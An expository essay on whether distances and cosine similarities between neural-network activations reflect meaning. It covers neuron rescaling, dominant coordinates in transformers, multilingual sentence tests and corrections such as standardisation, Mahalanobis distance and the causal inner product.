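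Distances can still be informative when the shares are unequal. The easy features that dominate the distances do affect the network's answers, so a large distance can reveal a difference that the network uses. A small distance is harder to interpret, because the inputs may still differ in a feature that matters just as much but has a small share.

### Rescaling a neuron

The shares can change even if the network's behaviour doesn't. As the introduction mentioned, if a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, one can double every term in its sum and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's outputs. This function is called ReLU, and any positive factor $c$ works as well as 2 because

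$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant $c$ scales its activation by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change exactly. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this for any neuron in a fully connected ReLU network.

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and the network's output is 4 times the first activation plus the second. Three inputs produce the activations A = (1, 3), B = (2, 3) and C = (1, 6), which give outputs of 7, 11 and 10. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, from 4 to 0.4, the activations become (10, 3), (20, 3) and (10, 6), and the outputs stay the same.

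| | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 1 | 3 | 0.965 | 0.988 |
| first neuron multiplied by 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.969 |

Between the two versions of the network, the nearest neighbour of A changes from B to C by Euclidean distance and from C to B by cosine similarity. Both versions give the same output for every input, so no test of the outputs could show which version is right.

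*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on simplifying networks, points out that a neuron's variance grows with the square of the factor. Choosing a different factor for each neuron can therefore put the neurons in any order of variance. However, the variance multiplied by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights stays the same. Multiplying each neuron's difference by the length of its outgoing weights applies the same correction to a distance. In the example, A is then 4 from B and 3 from C in both versions. The corrected distance reflects how strongly each neuron affects the next layer, so it may not match what people would call similar.

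### The same freedom with cosine similarity

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a related problem in a method for recommending items such as films. The method learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Practitioners often use the cosine similarity between two items' vectors to judge how alike the items are.

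Two items with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we divide the second number in every item's vector by 10 and multiply the second number in every user's vector by 10, all the predictions stay the same, but the two items' vectors become (3, 0.1) and (1, 0.3), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.97. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a whole vector, but it still changes when the relative size of the vector's parts changes.

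Whether this freedom exists depends on regularisation, the penalty that discourages extreme solutions during training. Steck and colleagues analysed two kinds:

- One penalises only the product of the two tables of vectors. Every rescaling is then an equally good solution. If the vectors are long enough, one of these solutions gives any two different items a cosine similarity of exactly 0.
- The other penalises the users' and the items' vectors separately. This is similar to weight decay, a common penalty on the squared weights of a neural network. It leaves only one solution, apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine similarity.

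Steck and colleagues had no good measure of semantic similarity for real items, so they simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Different but reasonable rescalings gave very different similarities between the same items. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where the regularisation can differ from layer to layer.

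### How far training fixes the scales

One reply is that training doesn't leave the scales open. Weight decay, for example, favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Suppose the first neuron in the example has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. After multiplying the neuron by $s$, the penalty is proportional to

$$s^2+\frac{16}{s^2}$$

The weight decay penalty is 17 for the original network, 100.16 for $s=10$ and 8 for $s=2$. It therefore favours doubling the neuron's activation, which puts A at a distance of 2 from B. If the second neuron keeps its scale, B is again nearer to A than C is, although the difference between A and C affects the output less. The penalty selects one scale based on the size of the weights, regardless of what the activations mean.

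Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, offer another reason to expect less freedom. They analysed two-layer networks without non-linear functions and ran simulations of non-linear ones. Networks could compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations. But networks that tolerate small random errors in their weights had much less freedom and needed representations specific to the task. Extreme scales make a network less tolerant of such errors. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the first neuron's outgoing weight changes the output for A by 0.1 in the original network, but by 1 once the neuron's activation is multiplied by 10.

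The scale also affects later training, so it is not just an arbitrary choice of units. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a neuron alters how quickly its incoming weights change relative to its outgoing weights. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore develop differently if training continues.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem disappears if every vector has length 1 throughout training, because stretching one coordinate would then usually change the vectors' lengths. The proof overlooks some special arrangements, such as two-dimensional vectors whose two coordinates always have equal magnitude, but the argument holds for many varied items. CLIP and SimCLR normalise their final vectors during training. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because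 the vectors already reflect the coordinates' relative scales. Bouhsine also accepts that weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation each select scales in deep networks, with effects that are hard to see.

Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, shows the limits of this reply. It gives each channel a standard average and spread, but then usually multiplies the channel by a learned factor. Multiplying that factor and the constant added after it by 10, and dividing the following weights by 10, changes the channel's scale without changing the network's output. Normalising CLIP's final vectors likewise does not fix the scales of the hidden layers before them. Even a unique similarity can be a poor one, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the single solution under their second penalty gives the best semantic similarities.

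The trained scales are not random, which is the strongest reason to take them seriously. The easy feature had the larger share on average over ten training runs, and with every training algorithm that Lampinen and colleagues tried without dropout. The gap was only somewhat smaller in networks that used tanh, a function that levels off for large sums, so that a neuron's activation can't be multiplied by 10 and corrected afterwards. Training therefore considerably restricts the freedom to rescale neurons, but the distances it consistently produces in these networks mostly reflect the easy feature.

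## Distances between sentences in language models

In the small networks trained on known features, an easy feature could account for half of the average squared distance between inputs. In some layers of a language model, three of the 768 numbers in an activation determine nearly all the variation in distance, and such numbers often respond mainly to full stops or to the first position in a text. Researchers can correct for this in several ways, but different corrections can rank the same sentences differently, so researchers also need to justify their choice of correction.

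### A narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the activation vectors of individual words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model. If the vectors pointed equally in all directions, the cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words would average 0. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer, so the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone.

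A cosine similarity means little without a baseline, as with the software screenshots in CLIP. If the average similarity between random words is 0.99, for example, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random average from each measurement. In all three models, the adjusted similarity between uses of the same word in different sentences was lower in deeper layers.

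The cone itself does not affect Euclidean distance. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 and are 2 apart. Subtracting their average, (100, 0), changes the cosine similarity to −1 but leaves the distance at 2. Euclidean distance depends on how much each coordinate (each number in the vector) varies between inputs, not on how far its average is from zero.

### A few dominant coordinates

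Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 999 others have a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance is proportional to the sum of the variances, so the share of the first coordinate is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+999\times 1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}999}\approx 91\%$$

The other 999 coordinates could encode the whole meaning of a text and still account for only 9% of the average squared distance.

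Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates with values far from the others' in four transformers with 768 coordinates per layer: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random words.

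A large average in one coordinate would raise every cosine similarity by about the same amount, so it would not by itself make that coordinate dominate comparisons between pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the leading coordinates and tested how well the rest predicted the original measurements for pairs of words from Wikipedia. They removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average similarity for cosine similarity, and those with the greatest variance for Euclidean distance. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each original measure that the remaining coordinates could predict after three were removed.

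| | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 25.7 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 97.4 | 35.2 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 33.3 | 23.2 |
| BERT, layer 6 | 98.7 | 33.8 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 43.3 | 4.8 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 98.9 | 21.4 |

Switching between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity does not always help when a few coordinates dominate, because the two measures fail in different models and layers. In layer 9 of GPT-2, three coordinates account for almost all of the variation in Euclidean distance. After one of them was removed, 99% of the variation was still predictable from the remaining coordinates, probably because the other two respond to the same words. In BERT, Euclidean distance was robust in most layers, even where cosine similarity was not.

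The published figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are harder to trust. In every layer, the Euclidean distance and cosine similarity values are identical to three decimals, which suggests a copying error.

#### What the coordinates respond to

In all four models, dominant coordinates were particularly sensitive to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between words in the first position was above 0.99, whatever the words were.

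Researchers often compute a vector for a whole sentence by averaging over all its tokens, so a very large activation on one token can affect the distance between sentences. Suppose the first token of every sentence has a value of 3,000 on some coordinate and the other tokens have 0. The average is then 300 for a sentence of ten tokens and 250 for one of twelve. The two sentences are at least 50 apart even if they mean the same thing, so the distance may largely reflect sentence length.

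Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the models' predictions depend on the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and compared the predicted word probabilities before and after. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between coordinates' effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT, and dominant coordinates often affected predictions more than typical ones did, though far less than their influence on similarity would suggest.

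These coordinates also partly explain, rather than a loss of information about the word, why Ethayarajh found that uses of the same word become less similar in deeper layers. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurements without the five leading coordinates, uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in every layer.

### One meaning in five languages

*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) tested whether distances between whole sentences reflect their meaning. The test used 1,200 sentences expressing 40 meanings, such as "hot", with four meanings from each of ten domains. Each meaning had six sentences in each of five languages: English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. Two of the six were close translations of sentences in the other languages, and four expressed the meaning more freely. In a blind check, native speakers of the four languages other than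 English agreed with the intended meanings in 94.5% of 960 judgements.

The table shows the seven kinds of pair, using "The object is hot" as one of the two sentences.

| Kind of pair | Example of the other sentence |
|---|---|
| exact translation | "Das Objekt ist heiß" |
| same meaning, same language | "It has a very high temperature" |
| same meaning, different language | "Man würde sich daran verbrennen" (you would burn yourself on it) |
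| same domain, same language | "The object is cold" |
| same domain, different language | "Das Objekt ist kalt" |
| different domain, same language | "Its surface has noticeable irregularities" |
| different domain, different language | "Die Oberfläche fühlt sich rau an" (the surface feels rough) |

Godoy Ortiz averaged the distance over all pairs of each kind. A layer counted as ranking the pairs by relatedness if all three same-meaning averages were smaller than both same-domain averages, and both same-domain averages were smaller than both different-domain averages. The models were small versions of Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4, with about 3 to 5 billion weights each.

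This criterion is strict, because a layer fails if a single average is out of place. If a difference in language adds 9 to the squared distance and a difference in meaning adds 4, "Das Objekt ist heiß" is 3 away from "The object is hot", while "The object is cold" is only 2 away. The layer then fails even though it encodes the meaning. The criterion is also lenient in one respect, because it compares averages, and a layer can pass even when many individual pairs are in the wrong order.

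#### What removing directions changed

With vectors averaged over all tokens, Euclidean distance ranked the pairs by relatedness in only 0% to 5% of each model's layers. Cosine similarity did no better. The uncorrected vectors were organised mainly by language.

Godoy Ortiz then subtracted the average vector $\mu$ and removed the $k$ directions along which the sentences varied most. With $v_1,\dots,v_k$ for these directions, each of length 1, an activation vector $a$ becomes

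$$a'=(a-\mu)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((a-\mu)\cdot v_j\big)\,v_j$$

The next table shows the percentage of layers with each of two distance orders, before and after removing five directions (eight for Pythia). Percentages are given as ranges across the four models. In the second order, exact translations are closest together, pairs with different meanings are farther apart, and free expressions of the same meaning are farthest apart.

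| Averaged tokens | By relatedness, before | By relatedness, after | Translations nearest, free expressions farthest, before | Translations nearest, free expressions farthest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cosine similarity | 0–5 | 19–76 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0–5 | 0 | 0 | 0–97 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 | 84–100 | 93–100 |

For cosine similarity, the figure rose to 19% in Gemma, 21% in Pythia, 59% in Llama and 76% in Qwen. In all four models, no new layers showed the order by relatedness until $k$ reached 4. This fits the explanation based on language, because the averages of five languages differ along at most four directions.

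Removing more did not always help. In Gemma, the number of successful layers fell from 12 to 6 as $k$ rose from 4 to 6, then reached 17 at $k=10$. In Pythia, 2 layers succeeded at $k=4$, none at $k=5$ or $k=6$, and 15 at $k=10$. A researcher who tried only one value of $k$ could easily reach the wrong conclusion about these two models.

Euclidean distance still did not order the sentences by relatedness, although it used the same corrected vectors. Differences in vector length are the likely reason. They may also explain why cosine similarity found more closely related photographs than Euclidean distance did. If freely worded sentences lie farther from the average than plain ones, Euclidean distance separates the two kinds even when their vectors point in similar directions.

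The results also depend on how a sentence is represented as a vector. When Godoy Ortiz used only the last token's vector, Euclidean distance did partly order sentences by relatedness in up to 21% of layers, compared with up to 55% for cosine similarity.

#### Why Mahalanobis distance gives another order

Exact translations were the closest pairs by Mahalanobis distance in almost every layer. Sentences in two languages that expressed the same meaning through different aspects, such as a high temperature and the risk of a burn, were farther apart than sentences about different subjects. In the middle layers of Llama that Godoy Ortiz examined, the average distance was 9.6 for exact translations and 17.4 for sentences that expressed a meaning through different aspects.

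The rescaling explains much of this. Godoy Ortiz kept the 128 directions of greatest variance and gave each the same weight. The averages of 40 meanings differ along at most 39 directions, so meaning can account for at most 39/128, or 30%, of the average squared distance. Language can account for at most 4/128, or 3%. Most of what remains must come from other differences, such as wording. Mahalanobis distance therefore stops language from dominating but also enlarges previously minor differences.

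Godoy Ortiz interprets the result to mean that the models arrange a meaning as a tight core of translations surrounded by a wide spread of other expressions. When Godoy Ortiz estimated the variances from different sentences, translations stayed nearest in all 92 variants of the test, but the complete order appeared in only 41. The wide spread may partly come from the sentences themselves, because free expressions of one meaning are deliberately worded to avoid sharing a sentence pattern, while pairs with different meanings can share one, as in "The object is hot" and "The object is cold".

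A small Mahalanobis distance between two sentences is good evidence that one is a translation of the other, but a large distance is very weak evidence that their meanings differ.

#### Finding a sentence in another language

The corrected vectors were also more useful in practice. In a retrieval test, Godoy Ortiz took a sentence in one language and searched for the one with the same meaning among 40 candidates in another. Guessing succeeds in 2.5% of cases. Using cosine similarity halfway through each network, the fraction of correct first choices changed as follows:

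| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.175 | 0.401 |
| Llama | 0.225 | 0.608 |
| Qwen | 0.346 | 0.726 |
| Gemma | 0.220 | 0.330 |

Even the original vectors did 7 to 14 times better than chance at retrieval, in layers that almost always failed the strict test of order. So vectors can fail that test and still hold a good deal of usable information about meaning. The retrieval results all use cosine similarity, so we can't assume Euclidean distance would gain as much.

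Plain Euclidean distance did better in a second experiment, which did not vary the language. Godoy Ortiz compared phrases that became more specific, such as "environmental audit report" from "report", with phrases that only gained ordinary detail, such as "written dated report". The sentences had nearly the same number of tokens. After four steps, the specific phrases were farther from the starting word than the ordinary ones in every layer of all four models, using activations averaged over tokens and no correction. The difference was often small, though. In Llama, Qwen and Pythia, the two groups' confidence intervals did not overlap in only 21% to 33% of layers, compared with 93% in Gemma.

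These results come from a single preprint, and larger models may behave differently. The sentences are also short and artificial, so differences in language may account for a larger or smaller share of the distance in ordinary text.

### Perpendicular vectors with the same information

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) asked whether vectors that are far apart must contain different information. They used four models from the same family, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra, and represented each sentence in three ways: by the average of its tokens, by the special token these models add to represent the whole sentence, and by one token chosen at random.

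In Electra and DeBERTa, the average vector and the special token's vector for the same sentence were almost perpendicular. Nastase and Merlo then trained simple classifiers on each kind of vector for 216 tasks about grammar, meaning and reasoning. On grammar and meaning, the classifiers performed similarly with either kind. In one task, which tests whether words such as "herself" agree in gender with the word they refer to, the classifier scored 0.931 with Electra's average vector and 0.875 with its special token's vector.

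RoBERTa showed the reverse. Its two vectors for a sentence were very close, but they scored 0.696 and 0.336 on the same task. The special token's vector also scored 0.336 on several other tasks, which suggests that the classifier had learned nothing and gave the same answer for every input.

Different kinds of vector could produce similar scores from different information, so Nastase and Merlo also trained a system on one kind and tested it on another. The system had to recognise which phrases a sentence contained and whether they were singular or plural. In both BERT and Electra, it worked well on kinds of vector it had not been trained on. The vectors must encode this information in much the same way, even though the angle between them is large in Electra.

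Two vectors can encode the same property of a sentence and still have a low cosine similarity. For example, let the average vector of a sentence be (10, 0, $x$) and the special token's vector be (0, 10, $x$), with $x=1$ for a singular subject and $x=-1$ for a plural one. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.01 because their first two numbers differ. Those numbers are the same for every sentence, however, and a classifier that uses the third number can distinguish singular from plural subjects with either vector.

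In this example, two vectors of the same kind are still 2 apart if the subjects of their sentences differ in number and 0 apart if they don't, so the distance is perfectly informative about number. The study is good evidence against judging what vectors encode by the angle between two representations of one sentence. It is weaker evidence about the usual practice of comparing different sentences using the same kind of vector. Nastase and Merlo say they also tried Euclidean distance but left it out because it added nothing new.

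### What justifies each correction

Each correction assumes that some differences between activations are irrelevant, but the corrections differ in which ones they ignore. Similarly, Yao and colleagues conclude that versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same.

#### Removing leading directions

Removing the directions of greatest variance makes sense if they encode something a researcher wants to ignore, such as language, but high variance alone does not show that they do. In the layer from the introduction, where "dog" has scale 2 and "outdoors" has scale 3, removing the leading direction leaves a distance that depends only on "dog". If the scales were swapped, the remaining distance would depend only on "outdoors". The researcher therefore has to check what the removed directions encode, or test the result on another task, as Godoy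 Ortiz did with retrieval.

#### Rescaling by variance

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, this reduces the dominant coordinate's share from 91% to 0.1%. The justification is that, without further information, there is no reason to favour one coordinate over another.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human ratings of word similarity. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and calculated cosine similarities for 4,577 pairs of words. Standardisation worked best, improving agreement with the ratings in all but the early layers of BERT. Removing the seven leading directions also generally helped, but agreement stayed poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Comparing the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values helped in all layers, though often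 less.

After standardisation, the last layers matched people about as well as the middle ones did. The advantage of middle layers in some comparisons may therefore come partly from the measure rather than from what the layers encode. This could also explain the low agreement that Fedzechkina and colleagues found for final-layer vectors, although they studied different models.

Standardisation rescales each coordinate separately, while Mahalanobis distance also rescales directions that combine several coordinates. Standardisation is enough when the problem lies in a few coordinates, as it did here. It would not fully remove a language difference spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates. Mahalanobis distance would, but it would also enlarge differences along every low-variance direction it kept.

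#### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) derived a correction from the way a model computes its output. The model gives each possible next token $y$ a score $h\cdot w_y$, where $h$ is the final activation vector and $w_y$ the output weights of that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states why plain distance is arbitrary here. If an invertible matrix $A$ multiplies all the output weights, and $A^{-\top}$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed) multiplies the activations, every score stays the same:

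$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Aw_y)=h\cdot w_y$$

Rescaling neurons is a special case of this freedom. Park and colleagues use meaning to choose among the possible geometries. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. For example, gender and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In the geometry that Park and colleagues propose, the directions of separable concepts should be perpendicular.

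The specific formula, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives it, uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$ of the output weights over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$ gives them equal variance in every direction, and the inner product becomes

$$\langle w,w'\rangle_C=w^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}w'$$

For output weights, the resulting distance is a Mahalanobis distance. For activations, the matching transformation is the reverse, $\Sigma_w^{1/2}$, so the squared distance between two texts is

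$$D_C^2=(h-h')^\top\Sigma_w\,(h-h')=\mathrm{Var}_y\big[(h-h')\cdot w_y\big]$$

The last expression is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between a token's scores under the two texts. In a vocabulary of three tokens whose scores differ by 1, 0 and −1, the variance is 2/3 and the distance, its square root, is 0.82. If all three scores differ by 5, the distance is 0, which is sensible because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

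A distance based on the model's output scores is largely unaffected by a dominant activation coordinate whose output weights are nearly the same for every token. If a coordinate varies by 100 but its weights vary by only 0.001 between tokens, it changes the tokens' relative scores by about 0.1, whereas a coordinate that varies by 1 and has weights that vary by 1 changes them by about 1.

The formula is firmly justified only at the end of the network, where activations feed directly into the output weights. It also counts rare tokens as much as common ones. *When Language Representations Interact* describes independent concepts as only approximately perpendicular in this geometry. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that plain Euclidean geometry still partly captures meaning in LLaMA-2, although the training objective doesn't single it out.

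#### Measuring the effect on the output

A researcher can also compare the model's predictions directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the next token before and after a change to the activations, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.022 nats. Timkey and van Schijndel used this measure to test the effect of setting one coordinate of the activations to zero. The measure can be used for changes in any layer, because the rest of the network turns the changed activations into new predictions.

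Near the output, this approach is closely related to the causal inner product. For a small change in the final activation vector, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its predicted probability instead of equally. In the two-token example, this approximation gives 0.020.

The effect on the output is the best guide to which differences the model uses for its next prediction, but it doesn't measure conceptual similarity. An output-based distance between the earlier texts about the Louvre and the hotel heiress would be near zero, because "Paris" comes next in both. The distance between two sentences about the same trial could be large if they lead to different next words. The measure can also miss information that the model stores at one position and uses only later in the text.

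### Where plain distance works

Every correction to Euclidean distance requires choices, such as how many directions to remove or which texts to use to estimate the variances. If the results barely depend on the measure, plain Euclidean distance is easier to justify because it gives researchers fewer chances to pick a favourable setting.

*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares the distances between words' input embeddings with human ratings of the words' similarity. Input embeddings are the vectors that represent single tokens before any layer has combined them with their context. The comparison covers 339 versions of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B saved during training. The correlation approached its final level early in training, within about 10,000 steps.

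They chose a main measure that compares the ranks of the coordinates because of the dominant coordinates Timkey and van Schijndel had found. They then repeated the comparisons of meaning with Euclidean distance and cosine similarity and got almost identical results.

With the rank-based measure, Pythia's final vectors also distinguished similar words from merely related ones. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.56 for similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but 0.21 for relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe, an older set of word vectors, had correlations of 0.59 and 0.50. The results looked nearly the same with Euclidean distance.

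The measures could be expected to agree, since the earlier study had found little sign of dominant coordinates at the input of GPT-2 and BERT. When the three leading coordinates there were removed, the remaining ones still predicted over 99% of the variation in Euclidean distance. The vocabulary result therefore supports using Euclidean distance for input vectors, but not for sentence vectors in later layers, where the choice of measure reversed some of Godoy Ortiz's findings.

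Repeating an analysis with several measures is an easy way to detect dominant coordinates, but it can't detect a bias that all the measures share. Papadimitriou and Prince found that as training continued, the distances between words increasingly reflected how common the words were. If frequency affects many coordinates a little, then two rare words will appear similar whether they are compared by Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or ranks.
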